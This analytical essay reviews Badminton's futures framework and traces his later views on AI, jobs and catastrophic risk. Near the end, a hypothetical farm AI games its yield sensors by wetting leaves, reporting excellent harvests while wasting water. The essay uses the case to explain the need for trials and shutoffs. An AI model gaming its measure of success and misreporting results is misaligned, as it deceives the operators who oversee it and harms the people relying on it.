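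Badminton defends explicit principles on the grounds that futures work without them can become "amorphous and directionless", full of exciting ideas that lead nowhere. That is a good reason to settle on principles early, but the consultant doesn't have to choose them. Organization X could ask farmers, street vendors and city officials to help write each pair, and label the two sides A and B until the scenarios were finished. The planners would then have to work out which future was worse, and for whom.

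### Too complicated to use?

The reviewer for Publishers Weekly found Badminton's explanation "convoluted" and could not see how the "what if" statements in step seven differ from the hypotheses in step one. The two may plausibly differ in purpose and detail. In step one, Organization X's planners might wonder whether fresh vegetables will become a luxury, and use that question to decide where to look for signals. By step seven they have trends, principles and a proposed solution, so they can write a statement with a date, a decision and its consequences. If Badminton intends this distinction, he should not leave beginners to work it out, since he presents the book as entry-level.

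The same reviewer judged the whole framework "too complicated to be useful". Badminton partly agrees, saying that it is complicated to read and was complicated to write, but that it was easy to draw on a big whiteboard and is something people have to work through. That may well be true of a workshop, but most readers have only the book. Even a workshop leaves little time, since his sessions with executives usually include at most three and a half hours of work. That allows 21 minutes for each of the ten steps, most of which have to cover two paths.

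Badminton has since moved towards simpler methods. In 2025 he contrasted the "fairly heavy" framework in *Facing Our Futures* with the "light and easy" book he was then writing, and he later announced *The Hope Engineer's Playbook* for September 2026. He also gives his audiences a three-step version: scan for signals and trends, write "what if" scenarios, and anticipate horizons. This version is much easier to follow, but it leaves out the opposed principles, the most distinctive part of the framework.

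### Other methods and the evidence

A quicker way for planners to imagine trouble is the pre-mortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein. A team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down reasons why. This can take less than an hour and suits a single decision, but the team doesn't also imagine a hopeful future, and the exercise isn't meant to explore how the wider world might change. Ordinary scenario planning is closer to Badminton's method. Planners typically choose the most important uncertainties, build a few contrasting worlds from them and test a strategy against each. CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, held a workshop of this kind on food, land and water in the Global South. Participants combined signals and drivers of change, including water governance and shifts in labour, into three worlds. In one of them, automation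 and AI transform Indian agriculture but create new social divides. That world would not fit neatly on either of Badminton's paths, because the same change brings both benefits and harm, as often happens in reality. The advantage of his framework is that planners must state their values openly, which they can avoid doing in ordinary scenario planning.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether organisations that use the framework make better decisions or get better results. The publisher of Badminton's book describes the method as "proven" but cites no study, and Rohrbeck and Kum surveyed their companies in 2008, long before the framework existed. Badminton's own evidence comes from his work with clients. One large technology company used some of their joint work to inform a multi-billion-dollar investment in Africa, but it first approached him in 2019, before he had developed the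 framework. An engineering company has done about ten projects with him, so it presumably finds him useful. But he says it now uses him mainly to speed up its thinking about signals and trends, and values the unusual perspective he has gained from scanning for many other clients.

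## AI, automation and control of technology in the book

None of the nine chapter titles in Badminton's book mentions AI or automation, and the only chapter named after a particular subject covers water, energy and food. Neither Badminton's summary for the Next Big Idea Club nor the passages that Bremer quotes mention AI. The book may still discuss AI somewhere in its 256 pages, but the full text and index are not freely available to check.

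Timing probably explains some of this. Badminton knew the subject from building neural networks as a student, but he wrote his draft in autumn 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a topic most boards wanted to discuss. He did write about technology in general and who controls it, and much of that applies to AI.

### One future for everybody

One of Badminton's principles in "Start with Dystopia" (2021) is that "narrow technology" imposes a single prescribed future on people, which he calls technological colonization. AI researchers use "narrow" differently: to them, "narrow AI" is a system that does one kind of task, such as playing chess. In Badminton's sense, a chatbot that can discuss anything could still be narrow if one company decides what part it will play in everybody's life.

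By 2023 Badminton was blaming "billionaire technocrats", politicians and investors. His summary parodies an entrepreneur's pitch, in which the future is "glorious, pristine, accessible" and needs only trust in science, several billion dollars and a few years. He objects that these groups want a closed system they can police through terms and conditions, which reduces people to users. He adds that they often care more about living to 120 and settling other planets than about looking after Earth. Bremer quotes a dystopian future from the book in which surveillance serves "the few people who want to shape the singular future".

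Badminton's charge is about motives, which he cannot prove. He would do better to argue from incentives, since a company that owns a platform earns more when its customers find it hard to leave, whatever its founder wants for humanity. He also does not mention that people accept the terms and conditions mainly because they find the products useful. In his positive future, everyone would own their identity and data. That would give people some say over what companies collect, but it would not change who owns the chips and data centres that AI runs on.

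The biography that Socrates published lists Google, Microsoft and Intel among Badminton's clients, but he still criticises big technology companies. In November 2024 he wrote that Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia seemed to keep growing even though they had cast aside work on design, innovation and long-term planning. This is an awkward concession because he argues that foresight makes companies grow, and he could only ask how long their growth would last.

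### The singularity

The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer foresee or control what follows. Badminton dismisses the idea as a blunt tool, which fits his dislike of any single future. On publication day in February 2023, he and Socrates discussed the "singular" future alongside the Californian Ideology, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1995 name for Silicon Valley's blend of counterculture and free-market belief. Badminton later quoted their complaint that the ideology's prophets treat political debate as "a waste of breath". If technology and markets alone determine the future, citizens and boards have nothing to decide, and futures work has no purpose.

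In an episode of the podcast Looking Outside, released by May 2024, Badminton described change as building up in layers. In reply to people who claim that change is faster than ever, he said, "If you think things are happening quickly you're not paying attention". He said much of what clients read presents change as a switch from one state to another, so he takes them through the stage in between, when old and new exist together.

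These are reasonable objections to using the singularity as a planning tool, because a board can do little with a scenario in which its decisions don't matter. But they do not show that AI will improve slowly, so an organisation that followed Badminton's own advice on preposterous futures would have to include very rapid AI progress among its scenarios.

### Ownership, jobs and loss of control

People who worry about AI may fear quite different harms. Suppose a company uses an AI system to set its prices. The company might use it to overcharge poor customers, in which case the system works as intended and the harm comes from whoever owns and directs it. The system might also put the sales staff out of work, even if the company treats its customers well. Or it might pursue its sales target in a way that nobody at the company wanted and the staff cannot stop.

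Each problem needs a different remedy. Competition law or data rights might restrain a greedy owner, and retraining or income support might help the sales staff. These measures would do little about a system that its own operators cannot control. Controlling such a system takes technical work, including tests before anyone relies on it and limits on what it can do without permission.

The published excerpts and summaries of *Facing Our Futures* discuss ownership at length. They do not directly discuss the automation of work, though the dystopian principle of putting technology before human needs would cover a company that replaces its staff without considering their welfare. They do not address loss of control over capable AI systems at all. Badminton may have had a view on this in 2023, but it does not appear in these texts. In the book's dystopia, "control" refers to companies and governments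 controlling people.

### AI since the book

In a November 2024 article, Badminton still wrote about AI mainly as a question of power. He listed generative AI among the hype cycles that technology companies keep recycling, along with crypto, the metaverse and cat videos, and recommended an interview with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru about whose interests AI serves. He also connected AI to the subject of his sixth chapter, warning that AI's water use could reach 6.6 billion cubic metres by 2027.

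By October 2025 AI had become the subject of the first of five talks Badminton was offering for 2026, "The AI Leader: Create Incredible Productivity, Profit & Growth". Six weeks later Badminton, who had advised a television series called *Age of AI*, dismissed talk of the "age of AI" as one of the tropes of disruption "peddled by so many".

He has remained sceptical of hype. In December 2025 he called the year one of "chaotic" AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He described an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices for several weeks, lost hundreds of dollars and bought odd stock. He concluded that agents find many routes to their goals, which he thought was mostly bad outside a controlled test, and that people will always try to trick them. These remarks about a small experiment are the closest he comes, in his own words,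 to the problem of control.

In March 2026 Badminton went further and wrote, "We are nowhere near AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI that can do everything a human can. His evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a test by François Chollet with 135 unfamiliar games and no instructions. Humans could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.37%. The scoring penalizes inefficiency heavily, so a system that needs 100 actions where a person needs ten gets only 1% for that game. Badminton advised executives to treat AI as a "copilot" or a limited part of a workflow.

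A low score on a new test is weak evidence that AI systems will keep scoring low. Badminton noted that they had gone from 3% to 77% on the previous version in under a year. His advice has also dated quickly, since by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Earlier the same month he had endorsed a paper in which Yann LeCun and colleagues argue that AGI is a flawed concept, because humans are not general either. If they are right, how far AI is from AGI is a poor measure of what it can do to a business.

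### Jobs and catastrophes

Badminton wrote about jobs directly in March 2026, when he summarised a paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Using payroll records, they found a 16% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while experienced workers' employment held steady. Young workers' employment fell mainly where AI automates tasks, and was stable or growing where AI helps them do the work. In August 2026 the same economists put the gap between exposed young workers and their peers at 19%, but found no widespread displacement.

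Badminton's summary is most interesting where he goes beyond the findings and asks what happens if companies stop hiring juniors. Senior staff would have nobody to train, experienced workers would become scarce and expensive, and eventually nobody would be able to check the AI's work. He imagines "God-like" AI alongside novice humans, which is odd because three weeks later he wrote that AGI was nowhere near. These scenarios give companies good reason to look beyond this year's savings, although the payroll data cannot confirm them. His remedy is less convincing. He suggests that an AI co-pilot could make a 23-year-old the equivalent of a 30-year-old associate, but he has just argued that expertise takes years of practice.

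In June 2026, Badminton summarised a survey on catastrophic AI risks by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to prioritise AI risks and to identify who is most vulnerable and who should be responsible. Badminton reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With realistic precautions, five still exceeded 10%.

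The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. The figures are therefore less apocalyptic than they sound. They are also expert judgements, because there is no history of AI catastrophes to count. Even so, the survey supports Badminton's older concern about ownership, because the experts ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks.

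The list of risks also includes misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Badminton repeats this without explaining it or saying how likely people are to lose control of AI. He advises companies to work out which risks affect them, assume that the supplier's model is imperfect, and add monitoring and human oversight. This is sensible, but it protects only a company's own use of AI, and the experts placed most of the responsibility on developers and governments. Badminton also suggests that companies that earn trust may beat those that move fastest. The survey gives less reason for hope, since a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit.

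AI was in the background of the book but is now central to Badminton's work, and he now discusses jobs and system failures as well as ownership. He has also become more practical, telling executives how to use AI and protect their companies, whereas he once mostly attacked the people who sell technology. Part of the change may be commercial, because these posts also advertise his talks.

### A "what if" question on both paths

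In January 2026 Badminton gave an audience in Luxembourg a set of "what if" questions, including what would happen if automation "supercharges (or burdens)" their business, competitors, consumers and supply chain. In April he put almost the same question to a group of English colleges, replacing "automation" with "AI" and leaving out the supply chain. Both versions list cost, time, access and efficiencies as things to consider. The question mentions the bleak possibility only in brackets, so people need the opposed principles from the book to draw it out.

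Suppose Organization X's planners ask, "What if, by 2035, an AI system decides what our indoor farms plant, how much water each crop gets and what every customer pays?" They then examine this scenario using the principles that put either human needs or technological capability first.

On the positive path, the system makes suggestions and junior growers decide. They learn the trade by finding out when the system is wrong. The company spends some of its savings on cheaper vegetables for school canteens, but a rival that employs no juniors undercuts it and wins two supermarket contracts.

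On the dystopian path, the company dismisses the junior growers and lets the system charge each buyer the most they will pay. A street vendor with no other supplier pays more for spinach than a hotel does. The wage bill falls and the operations director collects a bonus. By 2045 the senior growers have retired, and when a crop fails, nobody can tell whether the system or the seed caused it.

The comparison shows the board that the director gains this year, while the vendor loses immediately and the company loses ten years later. It also shows that the rival's lower prices put pressure on the board to dismiss the juniors despite its good intentions. The board could respond by tying the director's bonus to how many growers the company trains, or by asking the city to ban pricing by desperation. It could make these decisions without knowing how the AI works.

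But suppose the company trains the system to increase the yield its sensors report, and the system learns that wetting the leaves makes the sensors overestimate the crop. It would then waste water while reporting excellent harvests. This could happen on either path, because a kind board can choose a bad measure of success as easily as a greedy one. Planners who compare principles have no particular reason to think of this problem.

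To find the fault, engineers would have to weigh the vegetables and compare the results with the sensor readings, preferably in a trial greenhouse before the system runs a whole farm. They could also feed the system false readings to see how it responds, and check that staff can shut off the water without going through it. Repeated trials would help them estimate how often the system fails. Badminton's exercise cannot provide that estimate, but it could persuade a board to pay for the trials.
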